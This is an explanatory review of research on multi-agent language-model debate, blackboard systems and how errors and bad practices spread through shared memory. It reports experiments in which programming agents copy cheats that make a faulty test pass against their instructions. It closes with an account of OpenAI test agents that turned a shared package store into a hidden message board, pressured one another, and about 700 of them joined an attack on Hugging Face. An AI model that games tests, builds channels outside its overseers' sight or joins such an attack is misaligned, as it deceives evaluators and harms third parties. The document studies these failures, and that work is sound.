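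Yao and colleagues also followed the debates that began with disagreement and at least one agent right. On general knowledge, 63% of such debates between two Qwen agents failed to end with both right, and 32% of those among three failed to end with all three right. With a judge, the final answer was wrong in 46% of the two-agent cases and 36% of the three-agent cases. The figures with and without a judge aren't comparable, because a debate without a judge that ends with two of three agents right counts as a failure, even though a vote would give the right answer.

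A separate model, GPT-5-mini, measured sycophancy by rating how far each agent echoed others instead of reasoning for itself. On the commonsense questions, these ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned right answers and at 0.64 with how often judges chose wrong ones. The first correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the rating instructions list changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy. An agent that abandons a right answer for a colleague's wrong one therefore earns a high rating partly by definition.

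More direct evidence comes from changing the agents' instructions. Yao and colleagues wrote eight versions, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above everything else. The worst combinations usually consisted of peacemakers, and the best usually mixed the two types. The difference between the best and worst combinations was modest, at most 5.9 points. Changing the judge's instructions in the same way made almost no difference.

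### Reading colleagues or rethinking alone

Debate gives agents both a second attempt at a question and access to the other agents' answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effects of the two. Teams of ten identical agents answered a question and then revised their answers twice. Depending on the condition, each agent saw the other nine agents' reasoning, reasoning about unrelated problems, or only its own previous answer. Each team then voted.

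| Task and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Private revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Difficult exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Difficult exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Difficult exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

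Private revision beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that users pay for. When Qwen worked on mathematics, reading reasoning about other problems helped it more than reading reasoning about the right one. That text was still coherent mathematics, so Qwen may have picked up useful methods from it.

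The size of the gap depends on the settings. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made Qwen's answers more random, private revision fell to 60.0% on the exam questions and debate rose to 61.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

They also varied how many colleagues each agent read. On the exam questions, Qwen teams were right about 60% of the time whether agents read two, four or nine colleagues, but the average share of agents giving the most common answer rose from 82% to 85% and then 90%.

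On the exam questions, debate among Qwen agents ruined about as many answers as it corrected. Of the agents with a right answer, 12.9% switched to a wrong one, while 18.9% of those with a wrong answer switched to a right one. Of every 100 agents, about 60 started out right and 40 wrong, so debate ruined $60 \times 0.129 \approx 8$ answers and corrected $40 \times 0.189 \approx 8$. Bertalanič and Fortuna read the percentages as a net benefit that was then lost in the vote, but the changes had roughly cancelled out before the vote took place.

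### When corrections outnumber collapses

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, apply the same bookkeeping to the team's majority. They call a change from a right majority to a wrong one a collapse, and the reverse a correction. Three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions for three rounds, with these results:

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
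|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 146 | 6 (collapses) |
| Wrong at the start | 5 (corrections) | 43 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, which hides 11 changed outcomes.

In their main data, corrections outnumbered collapses by 804 to 251. The data covered 6,525 debates, each between three copies of a small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B or Phi-4-mini. Debate answered 553 more questions correctly than the opening vote, a gain of 8.5 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Choi and colleagues.

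Ties may explain part of the difference. Three agents facing a question with many options often give three different answers, and Li and colleagues broke such ties alphabetically. In a subset of the data, this rule decided about 10% of the majorities. If the tie-break yields a wrong answer at the start and the agents then settle on the right one, the debate counts as a correction, although the team never had a wrong majority.

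A follow-up that treated ties as undecided supports this explanation. With gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, debate raised the number of correct results by 48 out of 2,000. Corrections exceeded collapses by only 16, and changes into and out of ties accounted for the other 32.

The follow-up also repeated the comparison with private revision, and its result appears to contradict Bertalanič and Fortuna. Across 12 settings, private revision was between 1.4 and 4.8 points less accurate than debate when a tie counted as wrong. When a tie earned the expected score of a random pick among the tied answers, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points in favour of private revision. Much of the benefit of debate therefore came from avoiding ties. This matters less for a team of ten, because ten votes rarely leave a tie for first place.

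Li and colleagues tested 11 setups with models that reason at length before answering, and debate produced both collapses and corrections in all of them. At higher reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b started with more right answers, and debate changed fewer outcomes in either direction.

### When does debate help?

Debate has an advantage over any vote when each agent holds only part of the evidence. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on tasks where only the combined clues reveal the answer. They asked each agent for a public answer and a private one that nobody else would see.

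Their model asks whether a few right agents can win over a team that is mostly wrong. An outnumbered agent hides its view and repeats the majority's answer with probability $c$. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability $a$. If it speaks up, others may reconsider, and $\gamma$ measures how much more often that leads to the right answer than away from it. In each round, the number of right agents multiplies by

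$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

The correct minority grows only if $c$, the rate at which agents hide their dissent, is below the critical rate $c^* = \gamma/(\gamma + a)$. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, $c^*$ is about 0.55. At these values, the minority grows by 16% per round if agents hide their dissent 40% of the time and shrinks by 17% if they hide it 70% of the time.

In the experiments, the benefit of discussion did fall as agents hid more of their dissent relative to this critical rate. The pattern held on two of three outside benchmarks and was unclear on the third. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hiding and raised the benefit, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. To test whether hiding dissent caused the drop, Mansuri and colleagues forced the agents of four models to always repeat the majority's answer, and the benefit nearly disappeared. Forcing them to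 state their own view helped only gpt-4o-mini, because the other three models were already sharing their private answers.

Voicing dissent doesn't correct an error unless other agents change their minds. Reasoning models hid their dissent less often than other models but more readily adopted the majority's answer. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that supported other answers. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful.

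Agents running on different models can make different mistakes, but mixing models has had uneven results. In the experiments of Wynn and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 on mathematics when the team had one agent of each model, but a team of two GPT agents and one Mistral agent lost accuracy on all three tasks. A mixed team can also outvote its best member. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated for two rounds. The majority was right in 74.3% of cases, and in another 10.0% a minority had the right answer but was outvoted.

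Stated confidence could help agents decide which answers to believe if it reflected accuracy, but it usually doesn't. In the opening round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics test, Qwen agents' stated confidence averaged 99 out of 100 when they were right and 98 when they were wrong. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to weigh other agents' confidence. They also started debates from a more varied set of answers, which was more likely to include the right one. With these changes, debate outperformed both plain debate and the majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions. This is some of the best evidence in favour of debate, though the method requires extra training and extra opening answers.

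Another approach controls how agents in a debate influence one another. With Qwen3-8B, the method in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 76.3% in a plain debate to 85.0%. Agents with the right answer gave in to a wrong majority 18% of the time instead of 51%, while agents with a wrong answer adopted a correct majority's answer more often. A good debate needs both changes, because an agent that never changes its answer can't correct its mistakes.

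A single dissenter can make a model less likely to accept a wrong answer from its peers. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) compared how a model responded when three colleagues all gave a wrong answer and when one of the three gave the right answer. The dissenter cut the rate at which the model gave in by 54 to 73 percentage points, depending on how the prompt presented the colleagues' messages. A dissenter who stated the answer without arguing for it produced about 80% to 90% of that reduction. However, the dissenter in this comparison was always right, and an agent assigned to object regardless of the evidence will sometimes defend a wrong answer.

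### What does disagreement tell a human observer?

If agents answer independently, the split in their opening answers shows how far to trust the majority. For five agents that are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the figures are:

| Opening split | Share of questions | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70% |

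A human who checked only the 3-to-2 splits would review 44% of the questions and find 81% of the wrong majorities.

Sycophantic agreement removes this warning. Suppose debate turns every split vote into 5 to 0 without changing which answer wins. The team's overall accuracy is still 84%, but unanimous answers are now right only 84% of the time instead of 99%, and the human can't tell which questions to check. The Qwen teams that Bertalanič and Fortuna ran on exam questions came close to this. After debate, 90% of agents on average backed the most common answer, which was right 61% of the time. After private revision, agreement was lower, at 82%, and accuracy was higher, at 67%.

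The simplest remedy is to save the opening answers and show them next to the final one. Li and colleagues tested how well opening disagreement identifies correct majorities that later collapse. When they compared a debate that collapsed with one that didn't, the collapsed debate had more opening disagreement about 88% of the time. Collapses were rare in this test, so the figure is uncertain. Opening disagreement also preceded many corrections, so a human reviewer can use it to choose which debates to check, but not to decide which side is right.

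Initial agreement can mislead too. If all five report writers misread the same row, the opening vote is 5 to 0 for 14%, and there is no disagreement to suggest an error.

What agents say during a debate is a less reliable sign of their positions than the answers they give separately. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had teams of two or three agents, including GPT-5.6 models, discuss 50 opinion questions in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, compared with 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet they ended with their original option in 92% to 97% of cases. Heated objections may therefore reflect an instruction to object, and polite replies may hide disagreement that remains. Agents could change their minds more often on questions with a right answer.

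Some evidence suggests that agents may still disagree internally after adopting the majority's answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that an agent's original premise could still be detected in its internal activity while it stated the majority's answer. This doesn't prove that the agent still believed the premise, and in free debate the effect could be measured in only one model family. But it is another reason not to count an agent that joins the majority late as an independent vote.

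A human can use the reasons behind a split to decide what to do about it. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) recommends human review when agents describe a case in the same way but reach different conclusions, and more information when their descriptions differ as well. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tested this kind of sorting in content moderation. The sorting was better at identifying posts on which human raters disagreed than methods that measured only how much the agents disagreed. In the battery report, if two agents cite different rows for the growth rate, the table needs to be checked again. If they accept every figure but disagree on whether portable power packs count as home batteries, the person who ordered the report needs to decide.

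## What changes when agents share a blackboard?

A debate ends after a few rounds, but an entry on a blackboard stays until someone changes or deletes it. Agents can therefore build more easily on work they didn't request, but one bad entry can also mislead them many more times.

### A speech system from the 1970s

The first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program that evolved between 1971 and 1976, according to *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built it to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted about 90% of test sentences correctly.

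*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a system in which separate programs, called knowledge sources, each handled one part of the problem, such as syllables, words or grammar. These programs never called one another. When one posted a likely syllable on the blackboard, a monitor detected the change and queued the program that looked for words containing that syllable. A scheduler then ran whichever waiting program it rated most useful.

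The blackboard held guesses, each with a credibility rating and links to the guesses that had suggested it. It could hold competing guesses for the same stretch of sound, such as "till" and "tell". A rating program ran after every change, and a change to one guess carried over to all the larger guesses that contained it.

On a board like this, the battery team's growth rate would appear as two competing entries, 14% and 4%, each linked to a row of the trade association's table. If an agent lowered the rating of the 14% entry, the forecast built on it would lose credibility too, even if no agent remembered where the forecast came from.

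Hearsay-II was flexible, but it performed worse than HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon system, which compiled all its knowledge into a single network in advance. On the same test, HARPY misunderstood 5% of sentences, compared with 9% for Hearsay-II, and needed about a third as much computation. Erman and colleagues think one reason was that Hearsay-II had to discard weak guesses early, sometimes including the right one. They expected blackboards to be most useful for problems that have no established procedure.

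### Language model agents around one board

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) replaces the knowledge sources with language model agents. In its system, LbMAS, a control unit (also a language model) reads the question and the board, then chooses which agents act next. Each chosen agent reads the whole board and adds a message. The agents have no memory of their own, because the board holds everything they have written.

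Some agents are experts that the system creates for the question. Others have permanent jobs:

- **Planner:** breaks a difficult question into smaller tasks.
- **Critic:** points out errors and makes the agents responsible think again.
- **Conflict-resolver:** looks for contradictions and sends the authors to a private area to discuss them, after which each posts a new message.
- **Cleaner:** deletes useless or redundant messages.
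- **Decider:** gives the final answer once the board contains enough to support one.

If the decider hasn't answered after four rounds, every agent proposes an answer and a program picks the one most similar to the rest.

The conflict-resolver does part of what competing guesses did in Hearsay-II, but it works only if both versions reach the board. If the researcher posts 14% and no other agent looks up the growth rate, there is no contradiction to find.

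LbMAS averaged 81.7% on six sets of questions about general knowledge, science, reasoning and mathematics. Its agents ran on a random mix of two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Han and Zhang report that it beat three multi-agent systems with fixed structures by an average of five points, but it beat the best of these, the debate system ChatEval, by only 1.1 points. A single Qwen agent that reasoned step by step scored 80.1%.

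On competition mathematics, that single agent beat the mixed team by 76.4% to 72.8%. LbMAS scored 78.6% when all its agents ran on Qwen and 58.4% when they all ran on Llama, below a single Llama agent's 62.2%. The board therefore helped the stronger model a little and hurt the weaker one.

The control unit gave the clearest benefit, which was lower token use. Without it, agents decided for themselves whether to respond, and the team used about 3 to 4.5 times as many tokens for nearly the same accuracy.

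The results also show some false consensus. All agents agreed on 89.8% of the general-knowledge questions, but the team answered only about 85% correctly. On at least 4% of the questions, then, every agent must have supported the same wrong answer, even though the team included a critic and a conflict-resolver.

### Posting a request instead of assigning a task

Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, used a blackboard for a different purpose, to help agents answer questions from large collections of files without knowing which files were relevant. The system divides the files into groups and gives each group to a file agent, which studies its files in advance. Another agent searches the web.

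A main agent posts a request on the board, for example describing the columns it needs, and each helper decides whether it can contribute. In the hierarchy used for comparison, the main agent has the same helpers but chooses them by name, so it has to guess which one holds the right data.

The table shows average success on three benchmarks. The alternatives were the hierarchy, a search that retrieves the five most similar files, and a single prompt containing all the files.

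| Model | Best alternative | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

Salemi and colleagues report relative gains of 13% to 57%. The weakest model had the 57% gain, which amounted to less than three percentage points. On one medical question, the blackboard team found the file with the requested protein score, while the hierarchical team used a similar score from another file and answered 74 instead of 60.

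In a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard took about as long as the hierarchy but cost 1.8 times as much. Part of the gain may therefore come from consulting more helpers rather than from letting them volunteer. A hierarchy that sent every request to all its helpers would be a useful control.

The system also limits how errors in the helpers' replies spread. Salemi and colleagues had helpers write their replies to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that the helpers wouldn't influence one another. Replies therefore follow a star structure, and if one file agent misreads a table, the other file agents never see its answer. But a badly worded request reaches every helper at once.

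*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) points out that both of these systems still depend on a control agent. In its own design for long programming tasks, agents claim work from a queue, see what others are doing, and add findings that later agents can extend or correct. This design is closer to the team that built the C compiler. Its agents have good reason to trust earlier entries, because sharing findings saves work only if agents don't redo everything they find.

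### How an entry outlives its author

In the spread model, an agent that drops a false claim stops passing it on. With a blackboard, the claim can keep spreading after the agent drops it. The researcher can notice the mistake and use 4% from then on while the team's file of facts still lists 14%. The entry then acts like a hub with a correction rate of zero.

Even if each session is unlikely to rely on a false entry, the entry can affect many sessions if it stays on the blackboard long enough. If each of $N$ sessions reads the entry and relies on it with probability $p$, the expected number of affected sessions is $pN$. The compiler team ran nearly 2,000 sessions. If all had read the same false note and one in a hundred had relied on it, about 20 sessions would have gone wrong. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in blackboards for programming, where a poor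 early choice of strategy can dominate the later steps.

Agents can also apply an entry beyond the case it was written for. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a fact written by one agent or user may affect work done for another, so the system has to control who can rely on it. Suppose one client asks the battery team to leave out portable power packs. If an agent records only "exclude portable power packs", the next client's report may leave them out as well. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of accidental contamination in agents that keep shared state for several users.

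The entry's origin can disappear too. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads untrusted material and saves a short summary of it to memory. In a later task, an agent retrieves the summary and treats it as the user's history, a workflow rule or an earlier confirmation. For example, a manufacturer's sales claim could become "use the manufacturer's growth figure". The agent that retrieves this note can't tell that the figure came from an advertisement, even if the agent that wrote it could.

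Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because other agents may have copied it into summaries and plans. *Always-On Agents* calls this an open problem and notes that research on shared memory rarely tests it. Hearsay-II solved part of the problem with links that recorded which larger guesses depended on a smaller one. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that keeps a similar record for language model agents. It tracks who may read an entry, which version is current, where it came from and how it moves between agents.

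Agents can pick up habits as well as facts from a shared store. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), one agent's evaluator preferred, for example, long answers, and the agent's long answers went into the store. A later agent retrieved them and also wrote at length, although its own evaluator had no such preference. The bias spread mainly through the content of the stored answers, not through the way the system selected them. This effect didn't appear in every system.

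Stricter rules for writing to the board prevent some of these problems. In *PatchBoard*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) put a fixed program between the agents and the shared store to check the format of each proposed change and whether the agent may edit that field. They inserted 200 faults of each type into this system and two ordinary blackboards, and measured how often the faults reached the store.

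| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted entry | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Write without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

The fixed program can't check whether a claim is true. If the researcher has permission to enter the growth rate, 14% passes the checks as easily as 4%.

### A shared record with one cheat in it

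Vaid's 17 experiments on programming agents give the most detailed evidence on how a bad example spreads through a shared store. They included 20,111 agents in total, counting each live session once per round.

The faulty test in each programming problem expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, usually by returning the value it expected.

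In the team experiments, agents could open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because of the faulty test, the program labelled cheats as accepted and correct code as rejected.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In live teams of 4 and 16, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

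The difference between 94% and 4% overstates the effect of the record, because the agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others, so an agent with a cheating teammate was more likely to have such a problem itself. In an experiment that controlled the record's content, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 96% when it contained one and 100% when it contained three. The effect is still very large, but the baseline is much higher than 4%.

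That base came from one sentence in the live teams' instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of the teams' agents cheated even though their record was empty. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Every OpenAI model in the study and two small open models cheated more after an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, but it was the only Anthropic model in the study, so its result may not extend to the company's other models. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

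### Permission or method?

A cheat in the record could influence an agent in two ways. Its "accepted" label suggests that the team allows cheating, and its code shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

Four conditions from Vaid's experiments with gpt-5.6-luna help to separate these explanations. The table shows the share of agents who cheated.

| | No cheat in view | One cheat in view |
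|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Acceptance stated | 44% | 96% |

The four figures come from separate experiments with somewhat different settings, so small differences between them mean little. But both explanations clearly have support, because a statement about acceptance raised cheating when agents had no example to copy, and an example raised it when nobody had said anything about acceptance.

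A cleaner test of the effect of permission kept the code identical and changed only the label, so any difference in copying must come from the label. Agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted 96% of the time. They copied it 68% of the time when the label included one more line, which stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author. Agents often cited the acceptance when explaining their choice, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what influenced it.

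Vaid also used a probe to look for a sense of permission in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed, agents averaged 0.49 after a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weaker evidence than the behavioural results.

The label does not explain the 68% that remained after the audit. Some of that is probably due to the method, because the code still worked. The quality of the example also mattered. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied the experimenter's versions in only 11 of 84.

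Agents can also take an unlabeled example as a sign of what their colleagues consider normal. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Presenting the cheat as a teammate's work increased copying, but most agents copied it either way.

In a team with a shared store, a designer has to deal with both the approval and the visible method. Withdrawing approval reduces copying but leaves a working method in view. Admitting the underlying fault helped with some models more than others. A note above the code admitting that the visible test was wrong reduced gpt-4.1's copying rate from 86% to 44% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 61% to 32%, but gpt-5.6-luna's only from 95% to 81%. A header saying that the record was only for information had little effect.

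### What happens after a reviewer rejects the cheat?

Automatic tests can't detect a cheat that passes them, so Vaid also tried a reviewer agent that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheat in the record with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of the 172 (34%) cheated anyway, about five times the rate for agents working alone in the first experiment.

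The reviewer's rejection still seems to have worked better than an automatic one, since most agents copied a cheat that carried an automatic "rejected" label. One possible reason is that the automatic program also rejected honest code, so its label meant that the code had failed, not that the approach was forbidden. The experiments didn't compare the two kinds of rejection directly, so other differences between them could also matter.

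Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat in later work. When they went on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it hadn't, so the effect mostly stayed in the first agent's context. This is somewhat reassuring about handover notes, although the notes in this test described the work and didn't include a ready-made cheat for the new problem.

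### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent could read the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code. In some networks, an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, while in others the links were random.

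On the first of two problems, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating spread slightly more widely through random links, but this difference could be due to chance.

The planted cheater can't explain most of the first cheats. Each network had 191 live agents, so 11% is about 21 agents, and only six could see the planted cheater's code. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose code failed the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Seeing on the board that honest work fails can apparently push an agent towards cheating, which is a likely cause of the other first cheats.

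Cheating depended even more on the problem. Agents made 3,055 submissions on the second problem and never cheated. If the 2% figure includes these agents, part of the gap between 44% and 2% is due to the difference between the problems, not the influence of neighbours.

### Warnings and their timing

In the teams where the cheat had no label and warnings appeared in the team chat, one warning cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. The warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents sent warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. A message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference.

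Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat. After one warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, while 20% copied an unlabelled one. A note in the record from an honest agent, explaining why it had stopped, had no clear effect on how often agents copied an accepted cheat (78 of 84 did so with the note, compared with 81 of 84 without it). Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work, and having the system accept code only after hidden tests.

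For the battery team, this would mean checking the 14% figure against the trade association's table before adding it to the file of facts. If someone objects after the figure has been marked as approved, the agents have to weigh the objection against the approval.

### How widely do these results apply?

All 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the first cheat was planted. They show what happens after a bad example appears, but provide little evidence of how often one appears in working teams. The live teams also produced cheats of their own, mostly after reading that passing the tests meant acceptance.

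The task also left agents with no honest way to get their code accepted, which probably made a teammate's cheat more attractive than it would be if a correct solution could pass. Factual mistakes may spread differently, because an agent that copies a wrong growth rate of 14% usually believes it, whereas these agents had read a rule against the cheat they copied. The experiments are the best evidence so far that bad practices spread through a shared record, but their percentages shouldn't be used to predict how factual mistakes spread.

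### Should rejected work stay on the board?

A third of agents cheated after a reviewer had rejected the example, so marking bad work as rejected isn't enough to contain it. Removing it is the obvious next step, but Vaid didn't test this.

When Han and Zhang's cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points on three sets of questions. This is only weak, indirect evidence that deletion works better, because the largest difference was about eight questions out of 500 and the messages were redundant rather than forbidden.

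Failed work can also be worth keeping. Wei and colleagues store failing tests and repair notes on their blackboard so that later attempts avoid the same mistakes. Their system solved 7 of 13 problems from a 2025 regional programming contest within five attempts, compared with 5 for the best alternative. That comparison covers the whole system, including its search method, so it can't show how much the stored tests and notes contributed.

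One compromise is to keep rejected work somewhere the other agents don't normally read. Zhang and colleagues leave the shared store untouched and record every rejected change in a separate log, with the reason, so a person can still find out what an agent tried to do. However, their system also shows recent reasons for rejection to agents working on the same part of the store. A reason such as "wrong format" is harmless, but the next agent could learn to cheat a test from a reason that explains exactly how an earlier program did it.

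## What happened when OpenAI's agents built their own message board in July 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to test in isolation found a shared software store and used it as a blackboard. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves.

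### Isolated agents with one shared store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

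The agents were meant to work independently, with no communication links between them. But all their sandboxes got software packages from one internal store, which didn't keep its users' activity separate. An agent that could fetch packages could also leave something there for others to find. With 1,200 agents reading and writing, the store created $1200 \times 1199 \approx 1.4$ million possible one-way routes between them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes this as stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared place. Researchers first applied the term to nest-building termites.

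Agents were leaving messages for each other before July. OpenAI's technical report dates the first to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. Agents often wrote notes in shared places as a memory aid, and other agents then inferred that they weren't alone. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which agents had an official tool for working together and benefited from using it.

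Tasks that may have had no solution led many agents to the store. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because agents with hard tasks worked longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced this first step in an experiment where half of the agents couldn't finish their tasks. A single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. This made the channel easier to discover than in July, when agents had to work out for themselves that a package store could carry messages. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) cites a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute, where agents left one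 another instructions in a code repository.

### From requests for help to delegated work

The main board began late on July 8, when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Requests were common that first evening, but shared findings soon outnumbered them. These are the totals for July 7 to 13:

| Type of message | Number | Share (rounded) |
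|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as claiming a task | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The share of messages classed as coordination is probably too low, because the investigators sorted messages mostly by their opening characters. An assignment sent as a reply could therefore be classed as information.

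About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget left. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the bracketed word replaces a detail that OpenAI redacted). The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent reasoned that it should "build [a way to delegate], not own everything", and then sent hundreds of assignments.

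During its active periods, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. These estimates are rough because they combine two ways of recognising an assignment.

The agents that accepted PHASEONE[big]'s assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% of the 1,200 agents would be about 200. A partial hierarchy had formed on top of the blackboard, although nobody had given its coordinator any authority. Like the committed minorities at the hubs of the naming game, PHASEONE[big] had far more influence than its share of the group would suggest.

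PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed because it thought it should "obey collective", then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent argued that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have given in.

Agents also rebuilt direct messaging inside the blackboard. The list of messages had grown so long that some agents created personal inboxes. The first inbox, created on July 9, never received a message. Another agent seems to have had the same idea independently about five hours later, and others then copied it.

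Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid overwriting one another's work, with mixed results. In one team, an agent waited for the owner of a shared file to return, announced a countdown, and took over only when nobody objected. Another agent gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied. Any agent could also post under any name, so names were unreliable. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, at least 19 began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

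### The mistaken belief behind the work

Within hours, agents on the board found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags, but the agents believed it would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. No such check existed, yet most of the agents' later work, including the attack, was aimed at it.

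The board wasn't the only cause of this belief. The task instructions said that other approaches would fail, and agents had read the benchmark's published paper. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some had also read the benchmark's public code, which checks how an agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's internal version left that check out. The agents' belief therefore matched their sources but was wrong, and any agent that read the same paper could have reached it alone.

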